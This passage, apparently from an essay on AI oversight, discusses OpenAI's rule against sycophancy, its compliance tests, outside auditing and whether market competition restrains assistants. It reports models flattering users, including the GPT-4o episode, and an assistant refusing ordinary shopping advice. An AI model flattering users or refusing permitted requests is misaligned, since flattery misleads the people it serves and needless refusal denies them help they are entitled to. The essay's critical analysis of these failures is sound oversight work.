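Published rules let readers tell a broken promise from a deliberate policy, though OpenAI's rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the April 2025 update. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in March 2026 it released tests that measure how well they follow it. That is more than most government departments publish about their own mistakes. Still, the company produces the rules, the tests and the models, so its errors in all three may be related.

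Outside auditors are more independent but have less data. Anyone can repeat Lee's experiment, because it needs only paid access to the models. But many of the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and only the companies have records of those. The researchers published their prompts so that other developers could run the same analysis. Auditors would learn more if a company let them run that analysis on its users' real conversations, with privacy protections, and publish the results without needing its approval.

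OpenAI counts on competition to restrain businesses that build on its models. It expects those that restrict users too much to lose customers. That is plausible, because people notice when an assistant refuses. The user who couldn't get shopping advice from Claude could have asked Grok. Competition also keeps one company's mistake from reaching everybody.

It works much less well against flattery. A developer that made its assistant franker would be like the honest hotel that advertises what its rivals charge for parking, but many users would prefer not to know that they were being flattered. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some users will fight to keep a flattering model, and the ratings of Claude suggest that many others wouldn't notice that their model was flattering them.
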